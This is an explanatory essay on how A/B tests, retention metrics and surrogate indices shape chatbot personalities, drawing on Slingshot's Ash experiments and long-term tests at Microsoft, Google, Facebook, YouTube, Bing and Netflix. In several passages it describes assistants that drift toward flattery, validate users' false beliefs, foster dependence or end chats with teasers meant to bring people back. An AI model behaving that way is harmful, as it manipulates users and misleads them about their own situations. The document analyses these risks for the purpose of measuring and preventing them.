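Li and colleagues warn that "the optimization target is not user welfare". A person who comes back within six hours may have found the assistant useful or may have had some other reason to return, and the classifier can't distinguish the two. Li and colleagues therefore recommend using the classifier only to choose which candidates enter an A/B test, and leaving launch decisions to experiments and human review. Even this limited use affects what reaches the public, because a candidate that would have been better for users but brought fewer of them back may never be tested.

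### Ten candidates and eight rounds

To see how quickly an unwanted trait can accumulate, suppose a company has ten candidate versions of its chatbot that differ in usefulness, u, and flattery, f. The two traits are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. Users like both equally, so the test rewards u + f.

The sum has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. On average, the highest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's sum is about 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.18 above average. Since the two traits contribute equally, the winner gains about 1.1 standard deviations in both usefulness and flattery. If the company builds ten new candidates around each winner and repeats the process for eight rounds, flattery rises by about 8.7 standard deviations.

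Usefulness rises by the same amount, so the drift is easy to miss. Every release is a real improvement, and the company's tests correctly show that users prefer it.

Real tests also contain random error. If σ stands for the standard deviation of each trait and of the error, e, the average gain in flattery per round is

$$\Delta f = 1.54 \times \frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_f^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

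Random error slows the drift but doesn't stop it. If the error varies as much as the candidates' true scores do, the gain falls from 1.1 to 0.77 per round, or about 6.2 over eight rounds. If there is no random error but flattery varies only half as much as usefulness, it still rises by about 2.8 standard deviations of usefulness over eight rounds.

Offline screening would speed up the process. If a company used a perfect predictor to pick the best ten of 100 candidates for the live test, the winner would be the best of all 100. Flattery would then increase by about 1.8 per round and 14.2 over eight rounds. Existing predictors are far from perfect, so the true effect would be smaller.

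A real chatbot would not change this much at a steady rate. Candidates may become more alike, and users eventually tire of flattery, as the public reaction to HH showed. Selection would then stop favouring flattery once more of it no longer brings people back, but some users may be harmed well before that point.

### Eight real rounds on a mental-health chatbot

Slingshot AI has run a similar series of tests on Ash, its mental-health support chatbot. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes eight rounds. In each round, AI agents studied recent conversations and wrote up to three new system prompts. The company tested these against the current prompt for about 48 hours and adopted whichever most increased the share of users who came back the next day. In one round no new prompt did better, so the company kept the old one.

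Multiplying the winners' measured gains gives a 29.4% rise in next-day retention. This is too high, because the best result in a noisy test is usually partly luck, a bias known as the winner's curse. After correcting for it, Zhu and colleagues estimated the gain at 13.2%. Only two of the eight rounds gave a convincing result on their own, but the combined gain was statistically clear from the fifth round on.

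They chose retention because the app records it automatically, whereas many users don't complete clinical questionnaires. They also cite research in which people who used Ash more improved more on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. But people who are getting better may be more willing to continue, so this doesn't show that a prompt chosen to increase retention will help users recover.

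Slingshot took precautions that the ten-candidate example leaves out. Clinical experts reviewed every prompt before users saw it. The company also scored each prompt for safety violations and sycophancy, and refused to adopt any that did worse on these checks. It monitored the live tests and could withdraw a prompt automatically. A sycophancy check like this would stop flattery from building up if it were perfect, but in practice it can miss small increases. It also can't catch changes in traits it doesn't measure, such as a manner that makes people reluctant to end a conversation.

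### Harm that is already in the baseline

Each test in such a series compares a candidate only with the current version. If that version already harms some users, random assignment puts similar numbers of them in both groups. Suppose the current version makes 2 users in 1,000 seriously dependent on it each month, and the candidate does the same. The measured difference is zero, so the candidate appears safe. Likewise, a candidate that was only as sycophantic as GG would have raised no concern when tested against it.

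Let h₀ be the rate of harm under the original version and h₈ the rate after eight rounds. The total change is the sum of the changes between successive versions:

$$h_8 - h_0 = \sum_{k=1}^{8}\left(h_k - h_{k-1}\right)$$

Tests can miss each change in this sum, and so miss the total. A guardrail metric can also miss it if the company resets the baseline after each launch. If the guardrail allows harm to rise by up to 1% per launch and each of eight versions raises it by 0.9%, every version passes, but harm ends up 7.4% above its original level. Slingshot's retention gains became clear only when its researchers combined the rounds. Similarly, a company will see the total of many small harms only if it measures harm in every round and combines the results.

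A less flattering candidate can also be at a disadvantage when it is tested against a flattering baseline. Users who have grown used to praise may find the more honest version cold, as many did when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, and a short test would count their disappointment against it.

Habits can also pass from one version to the next through the training data. In one experiment, Meta removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so using emojis could not raise a reply's score. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the model copied the style of earlier messages in the conversations it was learning from. Flattery could spread the same way, though *CharacterFlywheel* doesn't report a test of this.

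The mix of users can also change between tests. People who dislike a flattering chatbot may leave, and the next test then draws on those who stayed. They may prefer even more flattery, even if the people who left would have preferred less.

Slingshot could have measured the total effect of its eight rounds by keeping some users on the original prompt throughout, but its policy forbids leaving people on a prompt that the company strongly believes is worse. Next-day retention across the whole app rose by 13.7% over the same period, close to the corrected estimate, but other changes to the app may have contributed.

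## When do effects fade, grow or reverse after a test ends?

Slingshot AI's 48-hour tests and Meta's seven-day tests measured how people respond to a new version in the first few days. People may use that version for months after launch, and their response can change as they get used to it, so an early gain may shrink, keep growing or turn into a loss.

### Novelty, primacy and user learning

A novelty effect is an early response to a change that shrinks as users get used to it. A primacy effect starts small, because users are attached to old habits, and grows as they adapt. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a website that rearranges its navigation. Experienced users may be slower until they learn the new layout, so a short test favors the old version.

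Both effects come from user learning, the part of a treatment effect that depends on a user's past experience with the new version. On the first day, a user may give a flattering assistant a thumbs-up because the reply is pleasant. By day 60, the user's reaction also depends on two months of praise. Some users may have learned that the compliments mean little, while others may have come to rely on them.

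Confusion, like curiosity, can produce a novelty effect. In one test, Microsoft replaced the Outlook.com button on its msn.com homepage with one that opened its Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the button next to it rose by 27%. In *Novelty and Primacy*, Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) believe that people kept clicking because they expected Outlook, and may have tried the neighbouring button to see whether it still worked. The increase shrank rapidly from day to day, and Microsoft stopped the test early to avoid annoying its users.

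A change can be worth keeping even after its novelty effect fades. When Microsoft made the Hotmail link on the same homepage open in a new tab, clicks jumped at first and then fell back. The long-term effect was still positive, so the company kept the change.

### A gain that becomes a loss

Suppose, with invented figures, that a warmer personality changes users' daily activity by the following percentage t days after they first get it:

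$$\text{effect}(t) = -1\% + 5\% \times e^{-t/10}$$

The effect starts at +4%. The second term is the novelty, which loses about half its size every week, and the first term is a permanent loss of 1%. The average over a seven-day test is

$$\frac{1}{7}\int_0^7 \text{effect}(t)\,dt = -1\% + 5\% \times \frac{10}{7}\left(1 - e^{-0.7}\right) \approx +2.6\%$$

A company that ended the test there would launch the new personality. But the effect falls to zero at t = 10 ln 5, or about 16 days, and then approaches −1%.

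A longer test helps less if the company looks only at the average since the start. That average is still +1.7% after two weeks and +0.7% after four. It doesn't turn negative until about day 50, although users have been less active than the control group every day since day 16. Weekly averages show the problem sooner, falling from +2.6% in the first week to +0.8% in the second and −0.1% in the third.

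These three figures are enough to forecast the long-run effect. The first drop is 1.8 percentage points and the second is 0.9, about half as large. If each later drop is also half the one before, the remaining drops add up to another 0.9 points and the effect settles at −1%.

Real data are too noisy for this calculation to work reliably. If active days vary between users as much as in the earlier example with 100,000 people per version, each weekly figure has a margin of error of about 0.6 points. If chance moved the third week's figure from −0.1% to +0.4%, the calculation would forecast a permanent gain of 0.3%.

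### Trends that are only noise

The simplest way to look for user learning is to plot the difference between the two groups over time. Kohavi and colleagues warn that most trends people see in such plots aren't real. In one Microsoft test, both groups had the same version, yet the difference between them started out negative and improved steadily over four days. Anyone who extended the line would have expected a gain by day six, but the difference soon settled around zero.

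An effect can seem to grow or fade during a test even when it is constant, because the first day's figure comes from relatively few users and can be far too high or too low. As more data arrive, the running average moves towards the true value, which looks like a trend. In a 21-day test of a change that does nothing, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the 95% range for the final result. Engineers who want their feature to succeed can easily mistake an early loss for a primacy effect, in which users respond poorly at first because they are used to the old version, and wait for the results to improve.

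Kohavi and colleagues suggest two further checks. Experimenters can look only at new users, who have no habits from the old version, or they can leave out the first week, since differences usually stabilise after that. Neither check would be enough in the example above. The second week alone still shows a gain of 0.8%, and new users have no attachment to the old personality but don't yet have months of experience with the new one.

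### Google's two designs

Google's search advertising group wanted to know whether people who see many poor advertisements learn to ignore advertisements in general. An ordinary long test couldn't measure this well, because changing the advertisements also alters clicks immediately, and this direct effect varies with the season and with other updates to the system. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, found that even small variations in the direct effect could hide the learning.

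Their first solution was to add a period after the test in which both groups get the same version. Google first checks that the groups behave alike, then gives one of them the new version for up to several months, and finally returns both to the same version. Any difference in clicking during that last period must come from what the groups saw earlier. The drawback is that nobody learns the result until the treatment has ended.

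The second design gives a reading every day. One group keeps the new version throughout. Each day, Google also picks a fresh group from a large pool of users who normally see the old version, and shows them the new one for that day only. Both groups see the same version on the same date, so the season affects them equally and only their histories differ. If L is the effect of user learning by day t, the estimate is

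$$\hat{L}_t = \bar{X}_{\text{long-exposed},\,t} - \bar{X}_{\text{freshly exposed},\,t}$$

Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads in this way. Users became more or less willing to click, depending on the quality of the ads they had seen, and the change levelled off along a roughly exponential curve. Studies usually took about three months. The results led Google to show about 50% fewer ads on smartphones over two years, which was good for both users and the business, although a short test might well have favoured showing more.

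Past experience can affect people long after a test ends. At Bing, Kohavi and colleagues found that the two groups in a 47-day experiment still differed in sessions per user until about the third week afterward. After a bug that gave people a very bad experience, the affected users hadn't fully recovered three months later. Bing regarded these lingering effects as a nuisance because it reused the same groups in later tests, whereas Google's first design deliberately measures them.

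Both designs would be harder to use on an assistant's personality. Someone who talks to the same assistant every day would probably notice if it became effusive for a single day. Returning to the old version could also upset people who had grown fond of the new one, as the loss of GPT-4o did. Their behaviour afterwards would then reflect that distress as well as what they had learned during the test. Google didn't have this problem because few people become attached to advertisements.

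### Difference in differences

Sadeghi and colleagues estimate user learning from an ordinary A/B test, with no extra groups. They divide the test into periods, such as weeks, and compare how much each group has changed since the first one:

$$\hat{L}_t = (\bar{X}_{B,t} - \bar{X}_{B,1}) - (\bar{X}_{A,t} - \bar{X}_{A,1})$$

If a holiday reduces everyone's activity by the same amount, subtracting the control group's change removes the holiday's effect. In the invented example, the estimate for the second week is 0.8 − 2.6, or −1.8 percentage points. In the msn.com test, the method confirmed that the effect on total clicks was fading (p = 0.008).

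The method needs fewer users because it compares people with themselves. Sadeghi and colleagues set it against a version of Google's second design in which groups switch to the new version one after another. Let n be the total number of users, σ² the variance of the metric, ρ the correlation between one user's figures in two periods, and k the number of groups in the staggered design. The variances of the two estimates are

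$$\text{Var}_{\text{difference}} = \frac{8(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{Var}_{\text{staggered}} = \frac{2k\sigma^2}{n}$$

A three-week test with weekly periods needs four staggered groups. If ρ is 0.5, the staggered estimate has twice the variance of the other estimate. A two-week test with daily periods needs 15 groups, and with the same ρ, the staggered estimate has 7.5 times the variance of the other.

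The difference-in-differences estimate requires an extra assumption, that the effect would have stayed constant if users had learned nothing. Suppose a warm assistant increases use more at Christmas, when some people are lonelier, than in November. That seasonal difference would appear as learning in the difference-in-differences estimate, but not in Google's comparison, because both of Google's groups would be using the warm version at Christmas.

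Another Microsoft test had about 300,000 users in each group. The new version showed a special page about the changes the first time each user opened the application after an update. Views of the regular page were 5.07% lower in the first three days, but by the third week the gap was 1.23% and no longer distinguishable from zero. The estimator detected the change within three days. Because each user saw the special page only once, the effect would have faded even if nobody had learned anything. The method measures any change in the effect over time, but experimenters still have to work out the cause.

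### Reversals on Facebook, YouTube and Bing

Facebook's ranking system combines predictions of engagement with quality terms, which push down material such as clickbait. The company randomly assigned some users to a feed with fewer of these terms. After one month, they were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that after two years they were less active than other users. Removing the terms against clickbait and advertising farms had the largest effect. A one-month test of activity would have given Facebook a reason to drop the quality terms.

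YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Three weeks later, watch time was down by 0.5%. By three months, it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group. A short test would have led the company to reject a change that eventually increased watch time, and that people may have come to prefer.

The effect also reversed in a Facebook experiment that ran for more than a year. The company filtered notifications so that users in the test group received only relevant ones. Sigerson and colleagues report that these users spent less time on Facebook at first, but more than the control group after a year. A plausible explanation is that they began to trust that a notification was worth opening.

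None of these three accounts gives the size of the later effect or its margin of error, and Cunningham and colleagues took the YouTube figures and Facebook's two-year result from books. Facebook and YouTube also kept changing while the tests ran, so each group used a series of different versions.

Bing's experiment with bad search results is better documented. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes how Bing gave some users an older, worse ranking algorithm for 47 days. The 2.2 million people in the experiment were split about equally into two groups. Someone in the treatment group who searched for "yahoo email" got Yahoo's homepage first, followed by a how-to article and a Wikipedia page.

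The share of successful searches fell immediately, and people issued over 2% more distinct queries per session on the first day. Sessions per user, the measure of return visits, rose for three days and then declined. The loss took almost two weeks to become statistically significant. Over the whole experiment, the treatment group was active on 0.3% fewer days.

That loss is small partly because the top three results stayed the same for most searches. Song and colleagues looked separately at about 5,000 people in each group who first made one of the badly affected searches after the third week. In the treatment group, daily sessions dropped by 5% within a few days and by as much as 20% later. The number of distinct queries rose for about a week, while people rephrased their searches, then fell below the control group's. People in the treatment group also began to use Bing for easier tasks,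 such as finding a website whose name they already knew.

The effect on the number of queries clearly reversed. The evidence for a reversal in return visits is weaker, because the early rise in sessions was not statistically significant and may have been chance. The successful-search rate was the most useful warning because it measured quality directly and fell on the first day.

### Effects that shrink or grow without reversing

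For more than a year, Pinterest tested badges, the small markers on an app that signal something new. The badges increased daily active users by 7% soon after the test began, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. Launching them was still a good decision by that metric, but a forecast based on the early result would have been too high.

Other effects are larger in the long run than in a short test. When the music service Pandora varied its number of advertisements, the effects after one year could be more than double those at two months. Facebook tried a feed closer to chronological order, and time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the experiment ended.

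Measures of return visits are especially likely to change in this way. Sigerson and colleagues report that a change in social media ranking may take around a month to have half its eventual effect on daily active users. If the effect builds up along an exponential curve, only about 15% would be visible on day seven. After a week, a personality that slowly drives people away could therefore look harmless, and one that slowly makes them dependent could look only mildly popular.

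### Why experimenters consider reversals rare

People who run these tests professionally mostly don't worry about reversals. Kohavi and colleagues "could not find a single experiment" at Microsoft in which novelty or primacy turned a statistically significant result into a significant result in the other direction. More often, significant gains grew and significant losses got worse. They concluded that extending a test had little value if it was clearly negative after a couple of weeks. Bing's experiment with bad search results doesn't contradict their finding, because the early rise in sessions wasn't significant.

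Fourteen years later, most of the 26 experts at the workshop run by Sigerson and colleagues also thought that an effect usually keeps its sign, and that reversals are overrepresented in published work because they make more interesting stories. Google has also found that short-run effects usually have the same sign as long-run effects, and a comparison of 200 tests at Netflix supports this.

The experts considered novelty effects common, though they disagreed about how often they matter. One platform ignores the first few days of data, but some participants thought novelty rarely changes a decision. If a feature's gain shrinks from 3% to 1%, for example, the company would probably launch it either way. Participants also found it hard to improve on the simplest forecast, which uses the early effect on a metric to predict the later effect on that metric.

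Most of the thousands of tests that a platform runs each year involve modest changes, and a search box that people find convenient on day three will probably still be convenient on day 90. The published reversals are a handful of cases from companies that together have run hundreds of thousands of experiments, so they don't justify assuming that a typical one-week gain will turn into a loss.

But the experts also explained why their evidence is limited. Long experiments are expensive, so few exist, and companies tend to reserve them for their most important changes. Teams usually end a test early if its effect is very large in either direction. They are especially quick to stop treatments that look bad, so the remaining long tests provide more evidence about early gains than about early losses. Sigerson and colleagues say there is little systematic public evidence on how effects develop.

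These habits could hide both losses that later become gains and gains that later become losses. A team that stopped every test showing a clear loss after two or three weeks might have ended YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos before watch time recovered. If a test shows a gain, the company usually launches the new version to everyone, which leaves no control group to reveal a later loss. Facebook discovered the long-term loss from removing its quality terms only because it kept a separate group for two years.

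Even if only 1% of effects reversed, a platform that ran 10,000 experiments a year would have about 100 reversals, and it wouldn't know which ones they were. It would do better to concentrate its long tests on the kinds of changes whose effects are most likely to reverse. The workshop's list included changes to content quality or relevance, aggressive attempts to make money from players of online games, and some pricing experiments.

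### Is a personality change a routine change?

None of the reversals above involved a chatbot, so any comparison with an assistant's personality is an inference. Some personality changes look routine, such as a new system prompt that makes an assistant use fewer emojis or shorter greetings, and there is no obvious reason for a small early gain from these to become a loss. Chai's more engaging chatbots also kept their advantage in retention for thirty days, which is much longer than a typical novelty effect but still short compared with two years.

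Sycophancy resembles clickbait. People click on a headline before they know whether the article is any good, and users can give a compliment a thumbs-up before they learn whether the business plan it praised will work. Just as readers may stop clicking after enough disappointments, users who notice that an assistant praises everything may stop valuing its praise and return less often. At least one trial found that the appeal of relationship-seeking AI declined over time, which fits this account.

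The long-term effect of a complete personality change may also be hard to forecast because the change is so large. Sigerson and colleagues say that when an existing product changes radically, the early effect on a metric can be a poor guide to the later effect, but they don't list such changes among the likely reversals. A new personality affects every conversation, so it is probably closer to a redesign than to a new button. Its size makes the long-term effect more uncertain without suggesting which way it will go.

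The comparison with clickbait and bad search results doesn't hold when users can't tell that they are getting something worse. People notice when a search fails, and they can try another search engine. But someone who talks to an assistant about their marriage every night, and is told each time that their spouse is at fault, may never discover that the advice was poor. Users who don't notice have no reason to leave, so return visits may never fall, however long the test lasts.

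A reversal in engagement would at least warn the company. But if users were becoming dependent on the assistant, the effect on return visits might start small and grow for months, just as it would if they were learning to use it well. Google's designs and the difference-in-differences method could both measure that growth accurately, but neither could show whether dependence or learning caused it.

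## Can early measurements predict the long-term effect?

A company that can't wait six months for a result can try to predict it from what users do in the first week or two. The standard method is the surrogate index, a prediction of the long-term outcome that combines several short-term measurements. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one and what has to be true for it to work. The *Review of Economic Studies* published it in 2026.

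### Building a surrogate index

The company needs two sets of data. One covers past users and records how they behaved early on and how they were doing six months later. The other comes from the new A/B test and records which version each user got and what they have done so far, but not how they will be doing in six months, which nobody knows yet.

The company first uses the past data to fit a model that predicts the outcome, Y, from the early measurements, S, and from whatever it knew about each user beforehand, Z. With two early measurements, a simple linear model is

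$$\hat{Y} = b_0 + b_1 S_1 + b_2 S_2 + cZ$$

It then applies this model to everyone in the new test, which gives each person a predicted outcome, and compares the averages of the two groups:

$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{index}} = \bar{\hat{Y}}_B - \bar{\hat{Y}}_A$$

Random assignment makes Z about the same in both groups, so the estimate is roughly b₁ times the effect on S₁ plus b₂ times the effect on S₂. Suppose that in past data, each extra active day goes with 2 more points on a six-month wellbeing scale, and each extra finished task goes with 1 more point. If a new version adds 0.1 active days but reduces finished tasks by 0.3, the index changes by 0.2 − 0.3, or −0.1 points. Without an index, managers would have to judge whether the extra activity made up for the lost tasks.

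Using several measurements also makes the index less likely to mislead. Athey and colleagues give the example of an online advertisement. Clicks usually predict purchases, so an index based on clicks alone would give a high score to a clickbait ad, even though the people who click on it have no interest in buying. Adding the time they spend on the seller's website would reduce the error. An index for a chatbot that relied only on thumbs-up ratings would have the same weakness, because users also give thumbs-ups to flattery.

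### Three assumptions

Let W be the version a user gets. Let S(1) and Y(1) be the early measurements and outcome the user would have with the new version, and S(0) and Y(0) the same for the old version. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and | means "among people with the same". Athey and colleagues need three assumptions.

**No confounding in the test.** Among people with the same background, the version a user gets has nothing to do with how that user would respond to either version:

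$$W \perp \big(S(0), S(1), Y(0), Y(1)\big) \mid Z$$

**Surrogacy.** Among people with the same early measurements and background, the version tells us nothing more about the outcome. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition of this kind for medical trials in 1989:

$$Y \perp W \mid S, Z$$

**Comparability.** The early measurements predict the outcome in the same way in the past data as in the new test. If P records which of the two datasets a person belongs to, then

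$$Y \perp P \mid S, Z$$

Random assignment rules out confounding in the test, but it doesn't guarantee surrogacy or comparability. Surrogacy is especially doubtful for an assistant's personality, because the personality keeps affecting users after the early measurements end. Comparability could fail if the past data came from people who mostly used the assistant for homework, but the new version attracts people who want company.

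The company can't check either assumption with the data it has, because the past data lack the version and the new test lacks the outcome. To test surrogacy, it would need to know the version, the early measurements and the outcome for the same people.

### A job programme in California

Athey and colleagues tried the method on an experiment whose long-term result was already known. Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a California programme, helped welfare recipients find work in the 1980s. In Riverside, researchers randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next 36 quarters, or nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The standard error, the typical size of chance errors in an estimate, was 1.2 points.

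Athey and colleagues then tried to predict this result without using it. They fitted a model to data on 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had taken part in the programme there, and applied it to the Riverside participants' employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first few quarters.

| Quarters of early data | Effect on employment so far (points) | Predicted nine-year effect (points) |
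|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

With six quarters of data, the index produced an estimate very close to the true effect of 6.4 points, with a standard error of 0.6. It predicted a gain of $239 in quarterly earnings, compared with a true gain of $249. An estimate that assumed the early effect on employment would last would have been almost twice the true benefit.

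With one quarter of data, however, the index predicted only a sixth of the true effect. Athey and colleagues could tell that six quarters were enough because they had the nine-year result to compare with.

With the full data, they could also test the assumptions. Among Riverside participants with the same record over six quarters, the programme changed employment over the nine years by only 0.4 points, which could easily be chance, so surrogacy looked plausible. Comparability looked doubtful because employment was about 1.1 points lower in Riverside than among people elsewhere with the same early record. The prediction was still good, perhaps because an error that affects both groups equally cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other.

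Without the surrogacy assumption, the six quarters of early data were compatible with any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4, so they weren't enough to tell whether the programme helped or harmed people.

The task was also easier than predicting a chatbot's effect on mental health. Athey and colleagues used six quarters of employment data to predict average employment over nine years, and that average included the same six quarters. A company that tries to predict users' wellbeing from active days has neither advantage.

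### The surrogate paradox

Suppose a company finds in its past data that each extra active day in the first week goes with 2 more points on the six-month wellbeing scale. A new personality adds 0.3 active days, so the index predicts a gain of 0.6 points. But the new personality also validates users' false beliefs, which lowers their wellbeing by 1.0 points in a way that active days don't record. Even if the extra use really is good for people, the true effect is

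$$\tau = 2 \times 0.3 - 1.0 = -0.4$$

Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. The treatment improves the surrogate, the surrogate goes with better outcomes, and the treatment still worsens the outcome.

The 2 points per day may also be misleading. People with steady lives and plenty of free time may use an assistant more, and they may also be doing better six months later for reasons unrelated to the assistant. If an extra active day causes a gain of only 0.5 points, the true effect of the new personality is 0.5 × 0.3 − 1.0, or −0.85. The index still predicts +0.6 because it uses the 2 points per day found in past data.

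Let b be the slope in the past data, β the real effect of an extra active day, τ_S the effect of the new version on active days, and D its direct effect on the outcome. The size of the error is

$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{index}} - \tau = (b - \beta)\,\tau_S - D$$

In this example it is 1.5 × 0.3 + 1.0, or 1.45 points. If extra use is itself bad for people (β = −1), the true effect falls to −1.3.

The paradox can also occur when the new version has no direct effect. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) describes a streaming service whose new feature greatly increases viewing among loyal subscribers and slightly reduces it among those close to cancelling. To use invented numbers, suppose 80% of subscribers are loyal and become active on 0.5 more days. The other 20% become active on 0.2 fewer days, and 5% of them cancel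 as a result. Average activity rises by 0.36 days, yet the service loses 1% of its subscribers.

A well-known example from medicine is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in the late 1980s. Heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, so doctors gave them drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The trial enrolled patients in whom the drugs had already been shown to do this, and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. Patients who took encainide or flecainide died at more than twice the rate of those on placebo, probably because the drugs could also trigger fatal rhythms.

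Athey and colleagues show how far wrong an index can be if surrogacy fails by a limited amount. Suppose that, among users with the same early measurements, the version changes the outcome by at most c points in either direction. Let ρ be the share of users on the new version, and ρ(S) the share among users with early measurements S. If comparability holds, the true effect lies within

$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{index}} \pm c \times \frac{E[\rho(S)(1-\rho(S))]}{\rho(1-\rho)}$$

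The fraction is close to 1 when users of both versions behave similarly, as they usually do in an A/B test. In the wellbeing example, a company that allowed for a direct effect of up to 1 point would get a range from −0.4 to +1.6. That range includes the true effect, but the company has to choose the limit c by judgment, since it can't tell from its data how large the direct effect could be.

### Netflix's 200 tests

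The strongest evidence that early measurements can predict long-term effects comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) re-examined 200 A/B tests of 1,098 new versions of the company's personalisation algorithms to see whether 14 days of data would have led to the same decisions as 63 days.

Zhang and colleagues' index used only one metric. It predicted each user's daily average over 63 days from that user's values on each of the first 14 days. They fitted the model either to users' behaviour before the test or to data from a similar test, and both approaches gave similar results.

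They report that the index and the 63-day result led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, but their other figures imply slightly less agreement. The 63-day result was not statistically significant for about 79% of versions, and the index was not significant for about 86.5%, so the two can't have agreed on more than about 92.5%. Agreement is also easy to achieve when most versions have no clear effect. Calling every version inconclusive would have matched the 63-day result about 79% of the time.

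The versions that Netflix would have launched are more informative. Of the versions the index favoured, 79% were significant improvements after 63 days (its precision). The index favoured 65% of all the versions that were significant improvements after 63 days (its recall). It never favoured a version that turned out to be significantly worse.

Zhang and colleagues argue that this is good enough to justify shorter tests. Shortening tests from two months to two weeks would let Netflix run up to four times as many, and an index that finds 65% of the improvements needs just over 1.5 times as many tests (1/0.65) to achieve the same total gain. The argument depends on the assumptions that extra tests require few resources, that the quality of ideas doesn't fall as the company tries more of them, and that the gains from separate tests add up.

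These assumptions are reasonable for a service that recommends films. They are weaker for an assistant's personality, because launching a harmful version can be a much worse mistake than missing a popular one. A company might give up several small gains in activity to avoid one personality that makes some users delusional.

"Long-term" also meant only nine weeks, and the outcome was the daily average of a metric that Netflix recorded in its own product and that Zhang and colleagues don't name. Because the 63-day average included the first 14 days, part of the outcome was already known when the index was calculated. Such an average can also stay positive for weeks after a version has begun to do worse than the old one. The Netflix results therefore support using early activity to predict average activity over two months, but they provide little evidence about whether a version will still be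 beneficial at six months or how its users will feel.

Yang, Eckles and colleagues tested the method over a longer period at the *Boston Globe*. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), they used six months of revenue and reading data to decide which subscribers to offer discounts. Their choices did about as well as choices based on the true long-term outcomes, and they estimated the approach would bring in an extra $4–5 million over three years. Sigerson and colleagues caution that the comparison had low statistical power, so it could have missed a real difference. Two companies at their workshop reported that effects on surrogate indices closely tracked the long-term effects in A/B tests, even if the predicted sizes weren't exactly right.

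### Evidence that the predictions can fail

The slope in a surrogate index usually comes from observational data, where nobody randomly assigned people to be more or less active. Pandora's 21-month advertising experiment had measured the true long-term effect, so researchers used it to check estimates from a range of observational methods. Some of these methods followed the same people over time or adjusted for many characteristics. Sigerson and colleagues report that the estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

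This suggests that a company can't eliminate confounding by free time just by adding more background information to its model, although it wasn't a direct test of a surrogate index. Workshop participants from media platforms doubted that anyone could fully remove this kind of confounding.

An early measurement can fail even when it is of the same quantity as the outcome. In *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy*, Liu, Levis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a trial of 2,139 people with HIV, comparing patients on the drug zidovudine alone with patients on other treatments. The outcome was the number of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, per cubic millimetre of blood at week 96, and the surrogate was the same count at week 20.

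Without assuming surrogacy, Liu and colleagues used the week-20 count to estimate that the other treatments raised the week-96 count by 62 cells (standard error 9.2). When they assumed surrogacy, the estimate fell to 31 (standard error 3.9). The 95% intervals, 44 to 80 and 24 to 39, didn't overlap. Among patients with the same count at week 20, those on the other treatments still had about 37 more cells at week 96, so much of the benefit didn't show up in the early count.

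The estimate that assumed surrogacy looked more than twice as precise, but it was probably much less accurate. Workshop participants had noticed the same problem on their own platforms. An index tends to have a narrow confidence interval because it leaves out the variation between people that the early measurements can't predict.

In the wellbeing example, suppose each version has 100,000 users, and the standard deviation is 2.2 for active days and 20 points for wellbeing scores. If the company waits and measures wellbeing directly, its 95% interval will run from about −0.6 to −0.2. The interval for the index, treating the slope as known, runs from 0.56 to 0.64. It is much narrower, but it lies entirely above zero when the true effect is negative. Adding users would narrow it further without correcting this error.

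A good surrogate can also stop working once a team tries to raise it. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform where engagement on day 7 might predict engagement on day 60 across past experiments. A team could then raise day-7 engagement by sending everyone a notification every seven days. People would open the app that day, but for a different reason from the people in the past data, so day-7 engagement would no longer predict day-60 engagement as it had before. An assistant could similarly raise next-day returns by ending each chat with a promise to reveal something tomorrow.

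This matters most for a company that trains its models on early measurements, because those measurements are then least reliable at predicting the long-term effect of the versions that score highest on them.

### Learning from past experiments

Workshop participants broadly agreed that companies should learn the relationship between early and late effects from experiments whenever they can. To do this, a company collects past A/B tests that ran long enough to measure both. Each test supplies one pair of numbers, its effects on the early measurement and on the long-term outcome. Because each test assigned users to versions at random, differences in users' free time can't explain a consistent relationship between the two effects. Economists call a random influence used in this way an instrument.

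Suppose the company has long-term results for three earlier changes that made its assistant warmer. The changes raised first-week activity by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 days, and lowered wellbeing at six months by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 points. The best-fitting line through zero has a slope of −1.3 points per day, even though individual users who are more active have better outcomes. For a new personality that adds 0.3 days, the line predicts a change of −0.4 points, which is the true effect in the earlier example.

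The prediction works because all four changes did harm in a similar way. If the past experiments had tested faster replies, the slope might well have been positive, and the company would have launched the harmful personality. Sigerson and colleagues report general agreement that a surrogate works well only for the kind of change the company used to learn it. Even then, it can become outdated as that kind of change evolves.

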